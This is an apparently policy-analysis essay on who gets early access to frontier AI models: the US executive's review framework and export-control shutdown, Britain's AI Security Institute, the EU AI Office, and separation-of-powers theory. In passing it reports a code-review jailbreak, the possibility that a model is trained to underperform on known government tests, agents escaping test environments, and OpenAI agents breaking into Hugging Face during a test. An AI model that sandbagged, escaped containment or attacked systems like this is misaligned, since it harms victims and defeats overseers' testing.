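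The order gives no role to Congress, the courts, the GAO or any inspector general. One could argue that "the Federal Government" includes Congress and the courts, so a developer might satisfy the order by giving them a model as well. But all the officials who design the framework answer to the president, and the order doesn't require them to report to anyone outside the executive. Its closing provisions also state that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that wanted to challenge its exclusion from the partner list would have to rely on some other law.

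Trump also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real and decides which patches are most urgent. Without this coordination, dozens of organisations scanning the same code could waste effort on the same flaw or overwhelm the code's maintainer with duplicate reports.

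Another provision directs CISA to help executive agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These groups include many of the defenders that Glasswing left out. Whether they benefit will depend on money and staff. On funding, the order only directs the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have money that could go to people developing AI tools for finding flaws.

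### Twelve June: a restriction by nationality

The order disclaims any mandatory licence for AI models but leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws intact, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The directive itself did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out.

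Anthropic did not explain why it couldn't keep serving Americans, but it probably could not tell which of its users were American. It said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and companies that sell software subscriptions don't usually check their customers' nationality. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

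The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

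If that account is complete, the directive was a poor decision, since no developer can promise to stop every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. But the account comes from the company that lost its product, and officials may have known something they did not tell it. Even so, nationality was a strange criterion for the problem Anthropic described, because a jailbreak works as well for a criminal in the US as for one abroad. Perhaps officials chose it because export controls, which deal with foreigners, were the power they could use most quickly.

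The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, the older model that Glasswing partners were using. Anthropic wrote that access to all its other models would continue, so those partners could presumably keep using it while everyone else, including paying customers of Mythos 5, lost the newer models. A hospital that had started using Fable 5 to check its code was worse off than a large software company that had been in Glasswing since April.

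The controls ended on 30 June. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts nineteen days of shutdown and observes that universities, health systems and banks learned without warning that the government could switch off an important supplier. They had no published criteria to consult and no defined process for restoring access.

### GPT-5.6 and the July report

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks after the directive, while Anthropic's models were still off. The framework meant to govern such previews was not due until August, so this was the first test of how the White House would behave without one. De Mooy writes that the process ran informally throughout those weeks. It had no legal basis and rested on government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The restricted rollout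 lasted two weeks. Outsiders could not tell when the government's review had begun, what would have justified extending it, or what would have happened if the time had run out.

OpenAI and the press gave different accounts of who picked the customers. CNBC reported in July that the administration was now choosing them. A White House official responded that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

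The official denied only that companies need permission to release a model, which leaves open whether the government has a say over who uses it first. The June order openly provides for such a say, at least as a joint decision. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it was informing officials or that it was asking their permission. To tell which, we would need to know whether officials have ever rejected a partner, and what OpenAI did about it. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, still with no published rules on eligibility.

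### The framework nobody could photograph

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three people told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

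Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended these briefings and talked to reporters. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments that limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Various officials take part in the review, rather than a single office. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions. It was still unclear which trusted partners would get access, or whether a foreign government could be one.

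The preference for nearly finished models means that testers examine something close to what the public will use, which makes their results more relevant. It also shortens the government's lead over everyone else, since an early research version might be months ahead of release. But if testers find a serious problem in a nearly finished model, the developer will be reluctant to retrain it.

Excluding open models makes sense for choosing users, because anyone can run a model once its weights are public, so there are no partners to select. It makes less sense for testing, since the government could learn just as much from 30 days with an open model before its release. The framework was never likely to reach the main foreign open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it was not meant for Chinese models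 such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Another source said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials had shared a draft of the framework and received the industry's edits, but did not let even the companies scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so attendees had to rely on memory. Some basic questions remained open, including who in government reviews the models and how a developer should approach the government. On how a new frontier model is defined, one source said the government simply expects companies to know when they are making one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the document still unpublished on 10 September.

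### What has changed since October

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which mainly requires them to police themselves. On 3 December, they met officials and agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and by 31 January 2027 each aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord may make the companies more careful if they keep to it, but it places no check on the officials who help decide which outsiders get a model.

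Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to produce a study of AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring), so the study should appear in February 2027. Scott Kupor, the vice chair, said in an interview that the Force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). One possibility was for independent auditors to report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance. When the Force started work, it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In November, the Justice Department added its own task force to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched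 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

The most important change for access has been to CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

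Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that by November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. The administration had hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. De Mooy cites reports that, within days of the June order, the administration told it to stop releasing its model assessments.

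Kratsios and Cairncross hold the offices consulted under the June order on which models are covered and how developers and the government choose partners. The people who test the models are therefore moving closer to the people who help decide who may use them. The case for having the executive test models is much better than the case for giving it a say in who gets access.

### Should the executive test models first?

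The criterion for the first job is the ability to test for national security hazards. The executive meets it partly because of what it knows. Suppose a model finds a way into a type of controller used in water plants. The developer's testers can tell that the attack works. NSA analysts may also know that a foreign intelligence service has been trying to break into the same controllers, and can warn the plants before anyone releases the model. A private tester without a security clearance could not do that.

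Secrecy also helps the tests. A developer that knew which tasks the NSA would use could pass by training its model to do badly on them, and an attacker who knew the tasks could learn which skills the government fears most. Even De Mooy, whose article largely criticizes the process, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. Governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

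Some secrecy is unnecessary, though. De Mooy points out that encryption export rules published the key lengths at which they applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a threshold that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. The usual proposal is to base the threshold on the amount of computing used to train the model. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer knows this number before training starts, so it can predict whether a review will follow. But it is a crude measure of danger. A company can keep its training just below the threshold, better methods can produce more capable models with the same computing, and a little extra training afterwards can add dangerous skills. De Mooy would therefore use computing only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model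 can do.

A harder problem is that the executive has its own interest in the models it tests. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and a flaw is more useful to its spies while it is unpatched. The NSA now decides which models are reviewed and may be among the first to use them. The June order allows for restrictions on use, so a developer could insist that the NSA only test its model. Press accounts of the August framework mention secure storage and logs, but no such restriction. Representative Lori Trahan wants to put oversight under civilian leadership, as in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act that she co-sponsors, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Civilian testers would still need help from the intelligence agencies, but an agency can share its knowledge of threats without deciding which models to examine.

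CAISI would be the obvious place for civilian testing if it were stronger. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House might alter or soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both groups could be right. If the centre were well funded but published nothing, it might test models very well, but outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had acted on its findings.

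There is a good case for letting the executive test powerful models early, at least if it publishes a summary of the results. That case supports giving a limited number of testers access to a model for a few weeks, in a secure place and with a record of what they do. It doesn't support letting a department use the same model for its ordinary work before anyone else can, and it doesn't help decide who should get access next.

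### Should it choose the other users?

Executive approval differs from other criteria because an organisation passes whenever officials agree to admit it, whatever their reasons. Still, it has advantages. The government may know that a foreign intelligence service has an agent inside a company on a developer's list, and may be unable to tell the developer why that company is a bad choice. Officials can also act quickly. In June they cut off two models within hours, while a new statute would have taken months at best. They can also keep the list of partners secret, which is useful because thieves could use a published list to work out where to look for the model.

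Another argument for the executive branch's role is democratic accountability. Critics of Glasswing complained that a private company had decided by itself whose software deserved protection first. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and the executive branch has a duty to rural hospitals that a company choosing its customers does not. The order's provision for hospitals, banks and utilities is an example of how the executive branch could act on that duty.

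The framework's legal basis is weak. As De Mooy explains, a president can't create new mandatory regulation by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power, so the framework has to be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The government's period of first access fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the order, which suggests that the companies have real bargaining power. But they were negotiating with a government that had recently designated one of them a supply-chain risk, and with which many of them hope to do business. Developers also can't consent on behalf of the companies left off the list, which did not agree to anything.

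Those companies might reasonably suspect favouritism. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House briefed large developers on the framework but largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right has asked it to publish the text. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that have never seen the rules may decide not to take part. Those firms would then lose any goodwill that comes from a completed review. Engadget points out that Google, Apple and Meta have donated to Trump's White House ballroom. There is no evidence that any donation bought access to a model, but without a published criterion the government has no good way to show that none did.

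The government could publish the criterion even if it needs to keep the partners' names secret. It could state, for example, that a partner must supply software to at least a certain number of hospitals or power stations, keep the model on isolated machines and pass a check for foreign control. A rejected company could then see what to improve, and the published requirements would be of very little use to anyone trying to steal the model.

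Outside review is also missing. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum period for government review, after which a developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If it failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the arrangement back to the legislature.

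Officials could object that appeals are slow and that a dangerous model can do its damage in the meantime. That is a good reason to let the executive act first in an emergency, but the executive should still have to explain itself afterwards, especially when the emergency lasts nineteen days. Anthropic had made a similar demand in June, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. De Mooy's scheme mostly protects developers, but a hospital or legislature that was refused partner status would need a right of appeal too.

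The last objection is about power rather than fairness. During the 30 days, the executive and the developer may be the only ones who have the model. This may well be harmless for one model, but suppose four developers each release three covered models a year and give the government the full period each time. If the periods don't overlap, the executive would have at least one unreleased model on 360 days of the year, although not always the strongest one. That could become a form of exclusive access if officials used the models for more than testing.

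Several things reduce this danger. Developers may refuse to take part or grant less than 30 days. They can forbid uses other than testing, and they also hold the model, so the executive never has sole access to it. The logs would help too, if anyone outside the executive could read them. A lead of a few weeks also may not matter much for most government work.

The executive's say over who gets access next would matter more if the public release kept being delayed, or if developers stopped releasing their strongest models at all. Only those on the partner list could then use them. A congressional committee that wanted to use one of these models to examine the NSA's budget could ask the developer directly, since the order doesn't forbid that. If the committee went through the framework, it would need the agreement of officials who work for the president, and the NSA is one of the agencies that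 designed the framework.

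## Evaluators and regulators: access without legal power, legal power without access

The White House wanted to see new models first, which affected foreign governments as well as American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) routinely tested American models before release, but only because the developers agreed. The European Commission lacked such access, and spent months asking for Mythos before it gained enforceable powers over the same developers in August 2026.

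### Britain tests by agreement

AISI gets models because it is good at testing them. The UK government set it up inside one of its departments in November 2023 to measure what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. Large developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable in advance.

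AISI's test of Mythos Preview shows what this access makes possible. AISI has a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. Mythos completed 22 of them on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos was also the only model to have completed all 32, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an April analysis by the law firm CMS.

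AISI published its assessment of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* notes. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its product sound formidable, so an assessment from a body with no commercial stake in the model was useful. Two days after the assessment, ministers cited AISI's findings in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that AI could now do work that used to require rare expertise.

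But AISI can't make a developer hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on companies' goodwill and only legislation could change this. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Regulating at the point of use may be sensible for an AI tool in a hospital, but it doesn't help a tester who needs the model before anyone uses it.

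The weakness became obvious in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time AISI had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI had recently published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but there is no sign that Anthropic was punishing it for this. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had the new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But AISI would have had no legal remedy even if Anthropic had been punishing it.

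Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. So AISI could lose access to a willing developer's models if the developer's own government objected.

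Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. By then AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He admitted that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long such an arrangement will last.

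AISI kept some access in September. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the same time as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 or a few days later. A tester is better off with several suppliers than with one, but a White House request can reach all the American suppliers at once.

### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, through its AI Office, powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It begins with a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply and by when, and the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory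 Powers*).

A company that does not make its model available for evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers in September that the Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall in extreme cases.

All of this is in a published law, so a developer in Europe can look up what the regulator may demand and dispute a demand that goes further. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the law with the classified threshold in the American order of June 2026.

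The process is slow, though. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August (Mondaq gives 29 August). The Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on sale. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Three days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Office was still analysing the first answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That was 11 weeks after the first requests, if Mätzler's date is right. In the meantime the two companies had released Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

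Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, the Office would have to use its power to test models, or send in experts who can, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, however good the Office's questions are.

### When does a model come under European law?

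The Commission's powers apply most clearly to models that a company has put on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not tests under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that many lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's opposing view that the rules do not apply while a model stays inside the test, but do apply once it escapes and affects the EU market.

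The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a break-in harms its victim just as much when an unreleased model carries it out. But it lets the Office act only after something has gone wrong. A tester who wants to find the danger in advance needs access while the exemption still holds.

A restricted release raises the same difficulty. In April CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for Mythos Preview, which a small group of partners was using. That became harder to argue once Glasswing had paying members in more than 15 countries. Mythos 5.1, however, went only to American organisations. A developer that keeps a model from European customers may also keep it from the European regulator, even though an attacker could use a stolen copy against European hospitals.

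The law is still useful because Europe is a large market, and a developer that wants to sell its best model there has to accept the regulator's powers at some point. But a right that begins when the model goes on sale can't replace the several days or weeks AISI gets with the model beforehand.

### ENISA waits for Mythos

The Commission got an EU body access to a Mythos model through negotiation, but that body was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office. Earlier, in April, European officials had little access to Mythos. Of the eight national cyber agencies Politico asked, only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office would not say whether it had access.

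OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models while officials were still pressing Anthropic for Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered to let ENISA into Project Glasswing at the end of May, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could see into EU systems through the model, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. Any public body that uses a company's model to look for weaknesses in its own network risks revealing them to the company.

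ENISA had not yet agreed terms when the US directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from the newer models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their preview access while ENISA was cut off. ENISA seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a model it was already using. If it had agreed terms two weeks earlier, it might have kept the preview as Cisco did.

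Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations even after the restrictions ended. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The agency could use Mythos only for defence, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier.

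The EU waited five months for access after Mythos was first announced. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models lag frontier models by eight months. If that holds for Mythos, ENISA lost more than half of the time in which early access would have given defenders a lead.

It is hard to tell whether the new legal powers helped persuade Anthropic. They took effect five weeks before the Commission confirmed the access, but the talks had begun much earlier, and the US restrictions explain much of the delay. Neither ENISA's defensive purpose nor its place in Glasswing depended on Article 92.

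### Reasons for refusing foreign bodies

The US government has given several reasons for holding models back. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that the developers are American companies and that the White House wants to secure American systems before sharing a model with partners. The White House also feared misuse when it opposed the wider release of Mythos in April. According to The Next Web, it said Anthropic might also lack the computing power to serve more users without making the model slower or less available for federal agencies, including the NSA.

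Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which carries the Politico report in Greek. The company could hardly ignore the White House, which had shut off two of its models in June. Developers are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, RUSI reports. Anything a company shows a regulator may be used as evidence against the company.

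The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders". American and British hospitals, for example, buy much of the same software, so a flaw that AISI finds often affects American hospitals too. AISI also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the US could lose that help by excluding AISI.

The American wish to patch first is reasonable, but it supports only a delay, not a refusal. For testers the delay should be short, since a few specialists working on isolated machines for a week won't give attackers much of a head start. Limited computing power might justify turning away 70 more companies that want to use Mythos every day, but a test uses far less. The risk of misuse is a better reason, because AISI is part of a foreign government and a model could leak from it. That risk would justify inspecting AISI's security, which American officials could do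 before the next launch.

Refusal also has a drawback for the United States. RUSI expects it to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. British companies including BAE Systems have already announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. A country that moves to Chinese models will have less reason to share its test results with Washington.

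### Goodwill and legal rights

Broadly, AISI needs the Commission's powers and the Commission needs AISI's staff, but the two may be hard to combine. AISI probably appeals to developers partly because it can't fine them. If Parliament gave it that power, companies might start sending lawyers to meetings instead of engineers, and might hand over only what the law requires, as late as it allows.

One solution is to separate testing from enforcement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. A British law could similarly give AISI a right to access each new model a fixed number of days before release, and leave any fines to another regulator. AISI would usually not need to invoke the right, because developers would continue to cooperate as they do now.

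A legal right of access would also help a developer that wants to cooperate. When the White House asks Anthropic to withhold a model from AISI, Anthropic can't cite a legal duty to share it, because British law doesn't impose one. Such a duty would at least give Anthropic a reason to refuse. RUSI similarly thinks shared standards for access would make political pressure easier for companies to resist. A legal duty would help much less against an export-control order, because the developer would have to break one country's law or the other's.

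The right is of little use without the people and facilities to exercise it, and the EU was not ready when its powers took effect. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it is advised by a panel of scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. But the secure testing platform that the Commission is developing with ENISA and its own research centre was not due until the end of 2026. If a developer had handed over its strongest model on 3 August, the day after the powers took effect, the Commission would have had to find somewhere safe to run it, which would be difficult because such a model is a valuable target for theft.

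Some institutions may not need the model if they can get the results from someone who has it. The Bank of England warned of risks from frontier AI in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A central bank can base a general warning on AISI's findings, but to learn whether a particular payment system would survive an attack, it would need someone to run a model against that system. JPMorganChase has had Mythos since April, so its supervisors may end up judging defences that the bank built with a better model than they have.

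### Evaluators inside the companies

Organizations outside government also test models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works in the building for months could see much more than one who gets a finished model for a few days. They might notice that a model behaves differently in training, or that staff are using a version with its safeguards off. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices had far less access than this.

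But unless a contract or law provides otherwise, the company chooses the embedded evaluator, decides which rooms and records the evaluator can see, and can end the arrangement. The evaluator may also want to be invited back. Even an honest evaluator could then press the company less hard on the last day of a test, when the results are ambiguous and the company is waiting to launch.

Statutory audits are required by law, whether or not the developer would have invited the auditors. Illinois has taken this approach in its bill SB 315, and the AI Act also requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. A developer that skips a required audit because it expects a bad result breaks the law, whereas breaking a voluntary pledge leads to embarrassment at worst.

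A developer can be required to undergo testing and still be tested poorly. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, tells them to give evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. One company might read it as a month with the model's internals and another as a few thousand queries. As RUSI points out, evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, so any definition would have to be revised often. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest starting by letting evaluators see the model's internals, because a law that guaranteed only queries would do little to help an auditor catch a deceptive developer.

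An embedded evaluator with a legal right to stay would combine an evaluator's access with a regulator's legal power. The law could require the developer to admit an evaluator, let a public body choose or approve that person, and forbid the developer to remove them without giving reasons. It would also have to protect the developer's secrets, since an evaluator with full access could pass them to a competitor.

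### Testing models for the government

The institutions in these cases all examine a company or its model. AISI tests whether a model can break into a network, the AI Office checks whether a developer has followed the law, and ENISA looks for flaws to repair. None of them is responsible for checking whether a minister has used AI unlawfully, and skill at testing models is a poor guide to which institution should be.

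AISI works for the executive, and its findings reached MPs through the head of the government. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI directors de Zoete and Burnikell, contained a warning that Burnham read in part to a parliamentary committee. In a letter of 7 September, another committee, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July to meet AISI and that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. AISI had been working with unreleased models all year.

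## What separation-of-powers theory asks of a body that checks the executive

Britain's AI Security Institute gets models early but has no power over ministers, while the Business and Trade Committee can question ministers in public. If the aim is to keep the executive within the law, it isn't obvious which body should get early access. Writers on the separation of powers have asked since the eighteenth century what one part of the state needs to restrain another.

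### Montesquieu and Madison on mutual checks

In Book 11 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge Montesquieu observed that people who hold power tend to abuse it until they meet a limit, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". If one body both makes and enforces the laws, it can pass an oppressive law and then enforce it oppressively. If it also judges disputes, its victims have no separate court to turn to.

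Montesquieu thought the legislature had a right to examine how the executive had carried out its laws, and should have the means to do so. But he did not want it to be able to halt the executive in the middle of an action, because executive work often consists of brief operations that can't wait. In his day, the means of examination were witnesses and papers, which are not enough for a legislature that wants to examine a million automated decisions.

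Vile (1998) explains in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* that readers have found two doctrines in Montesquieu. Under the "pure doctrine", each function of government belongs to its own institution with its own people, and no institution takes part in another's work. Under the second, the institutions are only partly separate, and each has some control over the others, such as a veto. The founders of the United States read him the second way.

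The terms on which a parliament should get a model depend on the doctrine. Under the pure doctrine, parliament needs a model only for legislating, so a developer could license the model for drafting bills and forbid all other uses. Under the second doctrine, parliament also needs the model to examine what ministries do, so a licence limited to drafting would leave out the most important use.

James Madison defended the second doctrine in *The Federalist 47* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays in favour of the proposed US Constitution. Critics had complained that the Constitution mixed the three branches. Madison replied that England, Montesquieu's own model, mixed them too, since the king could veto laws and the House of Lords tried impeachments. The American states also mixed them, including those whose constitutions declared the branches entirely separate. Madison called the accumulation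 of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if whoever held them had been elected. He accepted partial control over another branch, but thought it dangerous for whoever held the whole power of one branch to exercise the whole power of another.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison went further and argued that each branch needs partial control over the others. Written limits were only "parchment barriers", which the branches would overstep unless the others could push back. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that the people in each branch need both the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. They should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay. He made an exception for judges, whom another branch could appoint because permanent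 tenure would soon end their sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

Madison wrote that the means of defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". This is the best support in the classic texts for giving frontier models to institutions that check the executive. If AI multiplies what a ministry can do in a week, an audit office that still works at its old pace no longer has a commensurate defence.

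Madison is hard to enlist in support of strengthening a legislature, because he was mainly afraid of the legislature. He thought it was "drawing all power into its impetuous vortex", partly because it controlled the pay of officials in the other branches, and he wanted to divide it into two chambers and strengthen the executive. His rule was to fortify whichever branch is weaker. Madison can't settle whether that branch is now Congress, because the answer depends on the modern United States. His rule also limits what a legislature may do with an AI model. It could use one to find out whether a ministry had overpaid its suppliers, but if it chose the suppliers, it would be doing the executive's work.

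### Why AI might favour the executive

The economist Tyler Cowen raised the problem of access within government in *AGI and the division of powers within government* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). If the best AI is expensive or restricted for security reasons, someone has to decide which officials may use it. A president could call it a weapon and claim it at will. The security services might refuse it to members of the legislature, and a party that controlled the presidency and both chambers might have sole access.

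*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) makes the fullest case that AI will strengthen the US president. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, predicts that this will happen through five mechanisms.

Presidents have more power in an emergency, and courts usually defer to them, but in the past emergencies tended to end. If AI lets foreign attackers threaten power grids and banks constantly, the emergency may never end. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in effect.

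Another is near-perfect enforcement. Officials have always had to choose which offences to pursue because they couldn't pursue them all. A system that found every expired visa or tax error would remove the need to choose. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would punish people more than Congress intended.

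He also expects presidents to use AI to send each citizen personalised messages in enormous volume. The First Amendment doesn't prevent this because it doesn't limit the government's own speech. In national security, he expects what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box": nobody can fully explain how the AI reached its decision, and secrecy rules stop outsiders from seeing even what can be explained.

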